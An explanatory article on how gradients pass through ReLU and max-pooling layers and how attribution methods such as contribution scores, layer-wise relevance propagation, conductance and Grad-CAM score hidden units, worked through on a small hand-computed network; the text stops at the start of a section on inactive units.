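# Gradients and the masking of hidden units in ReLU and max-pooling networks

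## ReLU gates, max-pooling switches and the backward pass

A neural network that classifies images takes a list of pixel values and outputs one score per class, such as "dog" or "bus". Each number it computes between input and output is a hidden unit. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, and each position in each channel is a separate unit. To explain why an image got a high score for "dog", researchers often make an attribution map, which assigns a score to every input feature and usually appears as a heatmap over the image. Many attribution methods start from the gradient of the class score, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly.

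*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) points out that plain gradient maps are often noisy. Many methods try to clean them up by masking hidden units, which means blocking the gradient at units that seem not to matter for the prediction. Whether this helps depends partly on what the gradient already does at each unit, which is easy to work out in networks built from ReLU and max-pooling layers. Both kinds of layer let some numbers through unchanged and drop the rest, so for any one input we can list exactly which units take part in the computation.

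### The forward pass

In a forward pass, the network computes its units layer by layer, from input to output. The basic step is to multiply each number from the layer below by a weight, add up the products, and add a constant called the bias. The result, a weighted sum, is the unit's pre-activation, written z. A weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so a stack of layers that did only this could compute nothing that a single layer could not.

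The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the pre-activation z into the activation h = ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Equivalently, h = g × z, where the gate g is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is inactive on a given input if its ReLU outputs zero.

A max-pooling layer groups units into small windows, typically two-by-two blocks, and passes on only the largest activation in each window. The switch records which position had that activation. A pooling loser is a unit that is on but has a smaller activation than another unit in its window. Neither ReLU nor max-pooling has weights of its own.

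A network small enough to compute by hand shows all of this. It has two inputs, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and four hidden units without biases:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = ReLU(3) = 3
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) = ReLU(1) = 1
- h3 = ReLU(x2 − x1) = ReLU(−1) = 0
- h4 = ReLU(x1) = ReLU(2) = 2

A max-pooling window over h1 and h4 gives p = max(3, 2) = 3. The output is f = 2p − 3h2 + 5h3 = 6 − 3 + 0 = 3. On this input, h3 is inactive and the pooling switch selects h1 over h4.

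### The backward pass

The backward pass runs from the output to the input and computes the derivative of the output with respect to each unit. Training uses the same procedure to find how the network's error changes with each weight. For an attribution map, the weights stay fixed and the derivative is that of one class score with respect to the input. The quantity passed back through the layers is called the backward signal. It equals the gradient unless a rule changes it, as masking methods do.

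The backward pass uses the chain rule. If f depends on b, and b depends on a, then the derivative of f with respect to a is the derivative of f with respect to b times the derivative of b with respect to a. If a affects f through several units, the derivative is the sum of one such product for each unit. Applying the chain rule to each type of layer gives a short rule for that layer.

If z = w1a1 + w2a2 + bias, a small change in a1 changes z by w1 times as much. The backward signal at a1 is therefore the signal at z times w1. If several weighted sums use a1, their contributions are added. The bias does not appear in this product because it does not depend on a1.

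In a ReLU unit, h = g × z. Away from z = 0, a small change in z does not change the gate g, so the derivative of h with respect to z is g. The backward pass therefore multiplies the gradient at the activation by g to get the gradient at the pre-activation, which leaves it unchanged if the unit is on and makes it zero if the unit is off. At z = 0 the slope jumps from 0 to 1 and there is no derivative, so software has to pick a value, usually 0.

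Max-pooling outputs the largest entry in each window, so the derivative of the output is 1 with respect to that entry and 0 with respect to the others. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2018), a step-by-step derivation of these rules for convolutional networks, describes an efficient implementation in which the forward pass stores only the positions of the largest entries and the backward pass sends the gradient to those positions. When two entries tie for the largest value, the derivative does not exist. Any weighted average of the tied entries' derivatives can be used instead, according to *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018), though most implementations select one of the tied entries. Either way, entries below the maximum get a derivative of zero.

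In the example, the signal starts as the output weights, which are 2 at p, −3 at h2 and 5 at h3. The pooling switch sends the 2 to h1 and nothing to h4. The gates then act on the result.

| Unit | Pre-activation | Activation | Gate | Derivative of f with respect to the activation | Derivative of f with respect to the pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
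| h3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| h4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last step goes from the pre-activations to the inputs. The input x1 enters both h1 and h2 with weight 1, so its derivative is 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1. The input x2 enters h1 with weight 1 and h2 with weight −1, so its derivative is 2 × 1 − 3 × (−1) = 5. The units h3 and h4 add nothing because the signal at their pre-activations is zero. The input gradient is therefore (−1, 5). As a direct check, raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 makes h1 = 3.1 and h2 = 1.1, and the output falls from 3 to 2.9.

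The phrase "the gradient at a hidden unit" is ambiguous, as the row for h3 shows. The activation of h3 enters the output with weight 5, so raising it directly from 0 to 0.1 would raise the output by 0.5, and the derivative with respect to the activation is 5. But small changes to the inputs can't raise the activation, because the pre-activation is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0 until it becomes positive. The derivative with respect to the pre-activation is therefore 5 × 0 = 0. A program gets 5 if it reads the gradient just after the ReLU and 0 if it reads it just before, and both are correct derivatives of the same output.

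### One affine function for each pattern of gates

On any one input, a network of ReLU and max-pooling layers acts as an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant), although the network as a whole is not affine. *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson, 2019) gives a direct argument for ReLU networks. A unit with zero output adds nothing to any later sum, so deleting it and its connections doesn't change the result for this input. Every remaining ReLU has its gate at 1 and passes its pre-activation on unchanged. The remaining layers are therefore all affine, and composing them gives a single affine function.

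In their proof, Szymanski and colleagues do this one layer at a time. They write a unit's pre-activation as a weighted sum of ReLU outputs from the layer below, replace each ReLU output with its gate times its pre-activation, and drop the terms whose gate is zero. They repeat this for each remaining pre-activation until they reach the input. This gives a weight vector and a constant that together reproduce the unit's pre-activation exactly. They call these the switched weight vector and the switched bias, since both change whenever the pattern of gates changes. The result holds for any unit, hidden or output. To include max-pooling, they also treat the non-maximal units in each pooling window as absent.

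For the network's outputs the result reads f(x) = W(x)x + b(x). Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, writes out both terms. For a network with L layers of weighted sums, let W1, …, WL be their weight matrices and b1, …, bL their biases. Let D1, D2 and so on be square matrices that carry a layer's gates on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

W(x) = WL · D(L−1) · W(L−1) · … · D1 · W1

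and b(x) is the sum of all the biases, each multiplied by the weights and gates that lie between it and the output. A max-pooling layer adds one more factor to the product, a matrix of zeros and ones that picks out the winner of each window. This matrix need not be square, since pooling leaves fewer numbers than it receives.

In the example, the output weights over p, h2 and h3 are (2, −3, 5). Multiplying by the pooling matrix gives (2, −3, 5, 0) over h1 to h4, and multiplying by the gates gives (2, −3, 0, 0). These two vectors are the last two columns of the table above. Multiplying by the first layer's weights gives (−1, 5). Working through the product from the output end like this is the backward pass. The network has no biases, so b(x) = 0 and f = −x1 + 5x2 = −2 + 5 = 3, as expected.

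The gradient of each output is therefore the corresponding row of W(x). Near a given input the gates and switches stay the same, so W(x) and b(x) are constant there, and the derivative of output k with respect to input i is the entry of W(x) in row k and column i. The exceptions are inputs where some pre-activation is exactly zero or two entries of a pooling window tie. According to Armenta's analysis, these all lie on a finite number of hyperplanes, so a typical input is not one of them. Both terms are easy to compute. Automatic differentiation gives the row of W(x), and subtracting the product of that row and the input from the output gives the corresponding entry of b(x).

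A bias contributes to the constant term b(x) only if its unit has an open path to the output. If h2 had a bias of −0.5, its activation would fall to 0.5 and the output would become 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. The gradient would still be (−1, 5), and the extra 1.5 would be b(x), the bias times the output weight of −3. A bias of −0.5 on h3 or h4 would change neither the gradient nor b(x). In a network with no biases, b(x) is always zero and the output is W(x) times x. Ye (2025), in *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens*, uses this case to follow training on images of handwritten digits. Ye computed W(x) for the layers below the final classifier on each of 1,000 test images and projected the matrices onto a plane. Before training, the matrices for the digits 4, 7 and 9 were mixed together, and after training most digits had separate clusters.

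### Where the affine function stops

The affine function holds only as long as no gate or switch flips. In the example, the gates of h2 and h3 keep their values while x1 > x2, and max-pooling selects h1 over h4 while x2 > 0, so f = −x1 + 5x2 wherever x1 > x2 > 0. When x2 rises above x1, h2 turns off and h3 turns on, and the output becomes f = −3x1 + 7x2. When x2 drops below zero with x1 still positive, max-pooling selects h4 instead, and the output becomes f = −x1 + 3x2. The output is continuous where these pieces meet, but the gradient is not. At x1 = x2 = 1, for instance, the first two formulas both give 4, while the gradient jumps from (−1, 5) to (−3, 7). At the input (2, 3), the original formula gives 13, but the network computes 15.

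Not every combination of gates can occur. The pre-activations of h2 and h3 are negatives of each other, so the two units are never on together. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, similarly find that only three of the four conceivable patterns are reachable in a network with two hidden units. Large networks still have far too many regions to list, but explaining one prediction requires only the region that contains the input.

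Max-pooling over a window of two can be written as one ReLU and some additions, using the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), which Armenta also uses. For h1 and h4 it gives 2 + ReLU(3 − 2) = 3. The max-pooling switch is then the gate of a ReLU whose pre-activation is a − b, and a tie occurs when this pre-activation is zero.

One can write any activation function as a multiplier times its input, but the multiplier generally differs from the derivative. For tanh at z = 0.105, Armenta gives a multiplier of 0.9963 and a derivative of 0.9891. Satkiewicz and colleagues make the same distinction for the attention layers of transformers and for several smooth relatives of ReLU, where the gradient also depends on how the multipliers change with the input. For ReLU and max-pooling, the multiplier and the derivative are equal, so the gradient is both the slope of the output and the set of weights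 that the network applied to this input.

### Inactive units, dead units, pooling losers and zero gradients

A unit can contribute nothing to the input gradient for several reasons, which are easy to confuse because each puts a zero somewhere in the backward pass.

An inactive unit, such as h3, is one whose gate is closed on the current input. Its activation and the derivative with respect to its pre-activation are both zero, but the derivative with respect to its activation can have any value. Masking an inactive unit doesn't change the plain gradient, because the closed gate already blocks the signal. Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2019 that on average 48 percent of the units in VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, were inactive on ImageNet photographs. In a small convolutional network, the share was 83 percent on handwritten digits and 81 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour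 photographs. Their definition of "inactive" includes pooling losers, so the share of closed gates alone may be lower.

A dead unit, strictly defined, has zero activation over the whole input domain. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) uses this definition. In its test case, a tiny network with one input and no biases, checking the inputs −1 and 1 is enough, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every activation by the same number. Image classifiers have no such shortcut, so we can only observe that a unit stayed off on a particular sample. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore labels such units as dead on the sample, and notes that a high proportion of them can indicate a training problem or a sample that represents the data poorly.

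Norton (2026) explains in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* that a dead unit, unlike one that is inactive on a single input, is off for every example and so gets no gradient to learn from. Its weights stay frozen, and further ordinary training will not revive it. How many units die depends heavily on the inputs. Norton studied agents that learn the video game Pong with early layers left at their random starting weights. In the first trained layer, between 3 and 6 of 64 units were still alive at the end of training. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, between 59 and 63 survived. The unit h3 in the example is inactive at (2, 1) but active at (2, 3), so it is not dead. It would be dead if its bias were −10 and both inputs always lay between 0 and 5.

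A pooling loser has an open gate and a positive activation. In the example, h4 outputs 2, but the window passes on only the 3 from h1, so the derivative with respect to h4 is zero both before and after its ReLU. Szymanski and colleagues count these units as inactive whatever they output. Distinguishing pooling losers from units with closed gates is useful for masking, because a rule that removes units with zero activation catches h3 and misses h4, while a rule that removes units with zero derivative with respect to their activation does the reverse. In real networks, pooling windows can overlap, and a unit that loses in one window may win in another, so the gradient still reaches it. If every unit in a window outputs zero, the switch still points to one of them, but the gradient sent there stops at the closed gate.

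A unit can be active and still have a zero gradient, even without pooling. This happens when every unit it feeds is inactive. For example, if a unit with activation a = 2 feeds only a second unit v = ReLU(1 − a), and the output is 1 − v, then v = ReLU(−1) = 0 and the output is 1. Small changes in a leave v at 0, so the derivative of the output with respect to a is zero. The gradient can also be zero because paths cancel, as when a unit reaches the output through one path with weight 4 and another with weight −4.

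In the cancelling case, the unit is irrelevant as long as both paths stay open. In the other case, the unit matters, because setting a to 0 changes v to 1 and lowers the output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed the attribution method DeepLIFT with such situations in mind. It compares each activation with its value on a reference input, so information can pass back even where the gradient is zero. They left open how best to carry importance through a maximum without using its gradient.

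### Tests of attribution maps

An attribution map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network's output depends on. Researchers have several tests for faithfulness, but all of them have problems.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the highest-scoring down and measures how quickly the class probability falls. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to a blurred image and measures how quickly the probability rises. Remove-and-retrain, from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), replaces the top-scoring pixels in all training and test images with an average value and trains new networks on the altered images. A drop in accuracy then reflects lost information more than the odd look of those images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo,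 Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a weight randomisation test, which compares the map from a trained network with the map from the same architecture with random weights. They reasoned that a map that hardly changes cannot depend on what the network learned.

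## What it means for a hidden unit to contribute to a prediction

A method that masks hidden units needs a measure of how much each unit matters on the current input. Three measures are common, and a unit can score high on one and low on another. The sensitivity of a unit is the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's activation. The contribution score is the activation multiplied by that derivative. The ablation effect is how much the output falls when we set the unit's activation to zero and rerun the rest of the network, and it is negative if the output rises.

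Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use two investments to explain why a slope is not a contribution. Suppose an investor's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The second has the larger slope, 10 against 1.05, so the next dollar should go there. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. In this linear model, each investment's contribution is also the amount the investor would lose without it. In a network with ReLUs and max-pooling, a unit's contribution score can differ from the effect of ablating the unit.

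### Three measures on one network

In the running example, the output is f = 2 × max(h1, h4) − 3h2 + 5h3, and the input (2, 1) gives f = 3.

| Unit | Activation | Sensitivity | Contribution score | Output without the unit | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| h2 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 6 | −3 |
| h3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| h4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The unit with the highest sensitivity is h3, which is inactive and has no effect on this output. The contribution score multiplies this sensitivity by h3's activation, which is zero, so h3 scores zero. The score also avoids the ambiguity of "the gradient at a hidden unit", which could mean the derivative with respect to either the activation or the pre-activation. Since h = g × z, multiplying each derivative by its corresponding value gives the same result. For h3, the two products are 0 × 5 and −1 × 0.

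For h1, the contribution score is 6, but removing the unit lowers the output by only 2. As h1 falls from 3 to 2, the output falls at a rate of 2. Below that, the pooling window selects h4 instead, and the output stops falling. The contribution score is larger because it applies the slope at h1 = 3 all the way down to zero. The ablation effect equals the activation times the average slope between zero and the current value, which for h1 is 3 × 2/3 = 2. Ancona and colleagues give this identity for input features. The two measures therefore agree if no later gate or switch flips while the unit goes to zero. They always agree for a unit such as h2, which enters the output directly.

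The ablation effect is accurate for h1 alone, but adding up ablation effects is misleading for groups of units. If we remove h1 and h4 together, the output falls by 6, from 3 to −3. Their contribution scores also sum to 6, but their ablation effects sum to 2. If we remove all four units, the output falls by 3, which is again the sum of the contribution scores, while the ablation effects sum to −1.

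Ancona and colleagues call this kind of agreement Sensitivity-n. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every group of n features, the scores add up to the change in the output when we remove the whole group. They proved that none of the five methods they studied satisfies this for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot describe how features interact. In their experiments, the scores from removing one pixel at a time predicted the effect of removing small groups best, and the predictions got steadily worse as the groups grew.

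### Why the scores in a layer sum to the output

The contribution scores of h1 to h4 sum to 6 − 3 + 0 + 0 = 3, which is the output. The scores in a layer sum to the output whenever all paths to the output pass through that layer and the later layers have no biases.

To prove it, let a1, …, an be the activations in the layer and let F be the function that computes the output from them. Multiply all the activations by a positive number k. A weighted sum without a bias becomes k times as large. So does a ReLU's output, because ReLU(kz) = k × ReLU(z). Max-pooling selects the same winner as before, with k times its value. Passing through all the later layers therefore gives

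F(ka1, …, kan) = k × F(a1, …, an).

We differentiate both sides with respect to k and set k = 1. The right side gives F(a1, …, an). By the chain rule, the left side gives the sum of ai × ∂F/∂ai over the layer, which is the sum of the contribution scores. This leaves out inputs where a pre-activation is zero or a pooling window has a tie. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves the same result for the input layer, using a very small increase in k.

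In the example, the scores also sum to 3 after pooling, where p, h2 and h3 score 6, −3 and 0, and at the input, where x1 scores 2 × (−1) = −2 and x2 scores 1 × 5 = 5. Researchers call this property conservation or completeness. It is a weak check on individual scores, because a method that gave all 3 points to h4, which max-pooling discards, would also pass.

### What biases do

Biases in a layer or in earlier layers don't stop that layer's scores from summing to the output, because the activations already include them. In the earlier variant where h2 has a bias of −0.5, the hidden-layer scores are 6 and −1.5, which sum to the output of 4.5. The input scores are still −2 and 5, which sum to only 3.

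Srinivas and Fleuret recover the missing 1.5 by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the proof above applies to it and gives

f(x) = Σ xi × ∂f/∂xi + Σ bj × ∂f/∂bj.

The second sum, 1.5 in the example, is the constant b(x) of the local affine function, split into one term for each bias. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradient and these bias terms together the full-gradient. Their biases include the constants in batch normalisation, a layer type that rescales activations using running averages from training. They found that in practical networks these constants are often much larger than the explicit biases.

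Hobson (2022), in *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, a series of posts on visualising networks, also gives biases a share of the score by adding inputs that equal 1. Hobson argues that a large value sometimes comes almost entirely from a bias, and that a method that ignores this has to scale up the contributions of tiny inputs to explain the value. Suppose a unit has a bias of 10 and two inputs that add 0.1 and −0.09, for a pre-activation of 10.01. If the bias gets a share, it receives 99.9 percent of the unit's score, and the inputs get about 1 percent and −0.9 percent. If the score is divided between the inputs alone, one gets 10 times the unit's score and the other −9 times, because their contributions sum to only 0.01.

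An attribution method can account for the whole output without showing what the output depends on. Srinivas and Fleuret apply the full-gradient to 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the earlier example in which x matters even though its gradient is zero. The full-gradient assigns the whole output to the outer constant and nothing to x or the inner bias.

They also show that no attribution map on the inputs alone can both depend only on the local affine function, as the gradient does, and let us recover the output from the map and the input, though both properties seem desirable. An affine function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, or D + 1 numbers, while the map has only D. If the map varies continuously with the weights, some different affine functions must therefore share a map, and we cannot tell from the map which output is right.

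### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is an attribution method that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts with the output and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each added to the weighted sum. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, in the same way until it reaches the input. If unit i has activation ai and feeds unit j with weight wij, the basic rule is

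Ri = Σj [ai × wij / (zj + ε × sign(zj))] × Rj.

Here zj is the pre-activation of unit j, including its bias, and the stabiliser ε is a small positive number that prevents division by numbers close to zero. At a ReLU, the relevance of the activation passes unchanged to the pre-activation. In a max-pooling window, all the relevance goes to the input with the largest value.

With ε = 0, the rule divides the example's output of 3 into 6 for p, −3 for h2 and 0 for h3, and pooling passes the 6 to h1. The pre-activation of h1 is 3, with 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so x1 gets 4 and x2 gets 2. The pre-activation of h2 is 1, with 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, so x1 gets −3 × 2 = −6 and x2 gets −3 × (−1) = 3. The totals are −2 for x1 and 5 for x2, which equal each input times its gradient.

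This happens in every ReLU network. The proof works backwards from the output:

1. At the output, the relevance is f, which is f times the derivative of f with respect to itself.
2. Suppose that in some layer each unit's relevance is its activation times the gradient, so that Rj = hj × ∂f/∂hj.
3. Since hj = gj × zj, dividing by zj leaves Rj / zj = gj × ∂f/∂hj. This is the derivative with respect to the pre-activation.
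4. The rule then gives Ri = ai × Σj wij × ∂f/∂zj.
5. By the chain rule, the sum in step 4 is ∂f/∂ai, so the relevance in the layer below is again the activation times the gradient.

Max-pooling fits the same pattern, because the winner has the same value as the pooled output and receives its whole gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) derived the result in *Not Just A Black Box* by applying the rule through two layers and cancelling the activation between them. Ancona and colleagues proved a more general version, in which LRP equals the input times a modified gradient where each activation function's derivative is replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. This change makes no difference for ReLU. For the sigmoid, whose output at zero is 0.5, the ratio grows without limit near zero, and LRP produced no meaningful maps in their tests.

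In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to run LRP on language models such as Llama 3. They hold the multipliers constant during the backward pass and compute the input times the gradient with standard software. They suggest setting all biases to zero to check the code, because the input relevances sum exactly to the output only in that case.

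### What the stabiliser changes

Computing LRP as activation times gradient avoids the division, so it needs no stabiliser. Many implementations instead use the explicit rule with a positive ε, which multiplies the relevance passing through a unit by |z| / (|z| + ε). This factor is close to 1 for a large pre-activation and close to 0 for a small one. Applying the rule at every layer of the example gives the following scores.

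| ε | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | −1.53 | 4.51 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1.32 | 1.56 |

At ε = 1, h1 loses a quarter of the relevance passing through it, and h2 loses half. The negative effect of x1 runs through h2, so a large enough ε turns its score from negative to positive. The stabiliser therefore acts as a soft mask on units with small pre-activations, whatever they contribute. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, a 2019 study of recurrent networks, notes that the stabiliser absorbs relevance where the terms of a weighted sum are weak or contradict each other, and that a large ε tends to keep only the most salient factors. The terms in the sum for h2, 2 and −1, contradict each other in this sense.

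Whether ε is large depends on the scale of the pre-activations. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 at every layer of a ReLU network that models the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. The scores still resemble the input times the gradient, but their distribution is smoother.

The equivalence holds only for the basic LRP rule. Arras and colleagues report that other LRP rules work better for the convolutional layers of image models. One of them divides relevance only among the positive terms of each weighted sum. In the example, this rule gives all 3 points to h1, and the input scores become 2 and 1 instead of −2 and 5.

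### Four ways to rank units

A mask requires a ranking of the units. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) rank them by contribution score in RectGrad, a method that blocks the gradient at low-scoring units. To justify this choice, they compare four rankings on the function f = a1 + 10a2 − 100a3 + 1000a4 + b, at the activations (a1, a2, a3, a4) = (3, 2, 1, 0).

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Signed product | Absolute product |
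|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| a2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| a3 | 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| a4 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| Top unit | a1 | a4 | a2 | a3 |

Each ranking puts a different unit first. Kim and colleagues start by defining the most influential units as those that dominate the output. Here the output is −77 plus the bias, and the term −100a3 dominates it. Ranking by activation misses that term because it ignores the weights, and ranking by gradient puts a unit that adds nothing first. This part of the argument is sound. Because the function is affine, each product of weight and activation is also the unit's exact ablation effect, so the largest absolute product identifies the unit whose removal changes the output most.

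They then reject the absolute product. They argue that because a classifier chooses the class with the highest score, the most important units are those that raise the score most, which ranks a2 first. This replaces the original definition with a different one. It is reasonable to ask which units support a class, but it is also reasonable to ask which units the score depends on, and the score depends most on a3.

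The signed product for one class also doesn't show which units support the decision, because the decision depends on that class's lead over the others. Suppose a2 adds 50 to the score of a rival class and a3 subtracts 300 from it. Then a2, which has the highest signed product, narrows the lead by 30, while a3 widens it by 200. Shrikumar and colleagues noted in 2016 that a unit that contributes equally to all classes has no effect on the final probabilities. They proposed subtracting a unit's average weight across the classes from each of its weights. Arras and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining the difference between two scores, such as those for the singular and plural forms of a verb.

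Keeping the sign helped in some experiments but not in others. Kim and colleagues tried a variant of RectGrad that uses absolute products in all but the last layer. In the sample images they show, it often highlighted the background or missed the features that identify the object. Srinivas and Fleuret used handwritten digits to compare signed and absolute versions of a pixel map built from the full-gradient. When they erased pixels to turn an 8 into a 3, the signed version did better, shifting the log-odds by 12.93 on average against 8.26, though results varied widely between images. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of the pixels, which should leave the output unchanged, the absolute version did better, with an average relative change of 0.06 against 0.19.

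### Does the argument extend to many layers?

Kim and colleagues extend their argument to deep networks by induction. The base case is the last hidden layer, where the output is an affine function of the activations and the signed products are exact. For the inductive step, they assume that the rule selects the influential units in one layer, assigns each its gradient, and assigns zero to the rest. Near the current input, the output is then approximately a selected unit's gradient times its pre-activation, plus a constant. That pre-activation is an affine function of the layer below, so they apply the base case again.

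The approximation holds only while gates and switches stay the same, and removing a unit can flip them, as it does with h1. The inductive step also fails when nothing flips, because it treats everything that passes through the units the rule dropped as constant. A unit in the lower layer may feed both a selected unit and a dropped one, and its effect through the dropped unit changes with its activation.

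The running example shows this if we treat x1 and x2 as units in a lower layer. The rule correctly selects h1, which has the highest signed product, and drops h2. The signal that reaches the lower layer is then 2 for both units, so the products are 4 for x1 and 2 for x2, and the rule wrongly selects x1. With the unmasked gradient, the products are −2 for x1 and 5 for x2, so x2 ranks first. Running the network again confirms this order. Setting x1 to zero raises the output from 3 to 7, and setting x2 to zero lowers it to −2.

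The induction supports the unmasked contribution score as a description of the local affine function, but it doesn't prove that signed products identify the influential units at every layer once masking has begun. Experiments are needed to determine whether masking by that score gives good maps.

### Conductance

The contribution score uses the gradient at one point. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduces conductance, which adds up a unit's influence along a path. Conductance builds on integrated gradients, an attribution method for inputs. For each input feature, integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by that feature's change from the baseline.

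To get the conductance of a hidden unit y, we follow the same path from the baseline x′ to the input x. At each small step, we multiply the change in y by the derivative of the output with respect to y at that point, and then add up the products. If α runs from 0 to 1 along the path, this is

Cond(y) = ∫ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα, where dy/dα = Σ (xi − x′i) × ∂y/∂xi.

The conductances of the units in a layer sum to the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, whether or not the network has biases.

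Without biases and with a baseline of zero, conductance equals the contribution score. Scaling the input by α scales every activation by α and does not change the gates or switches, so the gradient is constant along the path. In the example, h1 grows from 0 to 3 with a gradient of 2, so its conductance is 6, and the other units have conductances of −3, 0 and 0. Like the contribution score, conductance therefore does not reflect that h4 can replace h1. With a different baseline, even a unit that is inactive on the current input can have a non-zero conductance.

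Biases can make the two measures differ. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a unit y = 2x whose value a later step caps at 1. At x = 1, y is above the cap, so the gradient and the contribution score are zero. The conductance is 1, because the output rises from 0 to 1 on the path from x = 0 before y reaches the cap. They also describe a unit y = x that feeds ReLU(y − 1). Its contribution score is too high when x is slightly above 1. At x = 1.1 the output is 0.1 but the score is 1.1, because the score leaves out the bias of −1. The conductance is 0.1, the same as the ablation effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the score is too high when x is slightly below 1, but the gradient there is zero, so the score is also zero.

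They tested the measures on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with 100 ImageNet photographs, scoring whole channels instead of single units. For the ten highest-scoring channels on each image, they compared each channel's score with the drop in the class score when they switched that channel off. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. For a sentiment classifier of text reviews, the correlations were 0.99, 0.88 and 0.19.

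Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the lead of activation times gradient an artefact, because switching off one channel at a time is much like taking a gradient. Their objection is a reason not to treat ablation as the only standard. But the correlation shows that the contribution score was a good estimate of the effect of removing a single channel in these models, and it took little compute.

Conductance was better than activation times gradient at finding channels that characterise a class. Dhamdhere and colleagues selected channels by their scores on training images from five classes and trained a linear classifier on those channels alone. With five channels, average accuracy over four sets of classes was 69 percent for conductance and 57 percent for activation times gradient. With 20 channels, it was 88 and 84 percent.

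The choice of baseline affects conductance, as it does integrated gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x1 and x2 the scores 10 and 6 at the input (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). Srinivas and Fleuret find this reversal counter-intuitive, because the slopes are 3 for x1 and 1 for x2 at both inputs. It makes sense if the goal is to explain how the output rose from its baseline value, since most of the shorter path lies in the region where x2 has the larger slope.

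### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, also combines activations and gradients, but it averages the gradients first. It usually works on the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a small grid of units. For each channel, Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class score over all positions and uses the result as the channel's weight. The score at each position is the weighted sum of the activations there. Grad-CAM then sets negative scores to zero with a ReLU and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

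If the gradient is the same at every position within each channel, averaging does not change it, so Grad-CAM's score at each position before the final ReLU is the sum of the contribution scores there. This happens when the network averages each channel over its positions and then applies one layer of weights. Otherwise the results can differ even in sign. Suppose h2 and h3 were two positions in the same channel, with activations 1 and 0 and sensitivities −3 and 5. The channel's weight is the average sensitivity, 1, so Grad-CAM gives the position of h2 a score of 1, although its contribution score is −3. The weight is positive only because of h3, which is inactive and contributes nothing to the output. Multiplying each sensitivity by its activation before averaging would have removed h3's influence.

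## When an inactive unit still matters

Every inactive unit has a contribution score of zero, so a method that keeps only high-scoring units discards all of them. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. An inactive unit outputs zero.
2. A zero output adds nothing to later layers.
3. What adds nothing to the computation does not explain the prediction.

The first premise is a definition. The second is arithmetic, since a weight times zero is zero and a zero cannot raise the maximum of a window of ReLU outputs. Both hold for the computation the network actually performed. Whether the third holds depends on the question being asked. An inactive unit adds nothing to the sum that produces the output, but the fact that it stayed off may explain why the output was not higher or lower. Szymanski and colleagues built their method on the first two premises but did not accept the third, arguing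 that the input patterns that deactivate units are also worth examining and that existing methods ignored them.

### A gate that opens

In the running example, raising x2 from 1 to 3 raises the output from 3 to 15, while the gradient predicts 13. Breaking the change down by unit shows where the prediction goes wrong.

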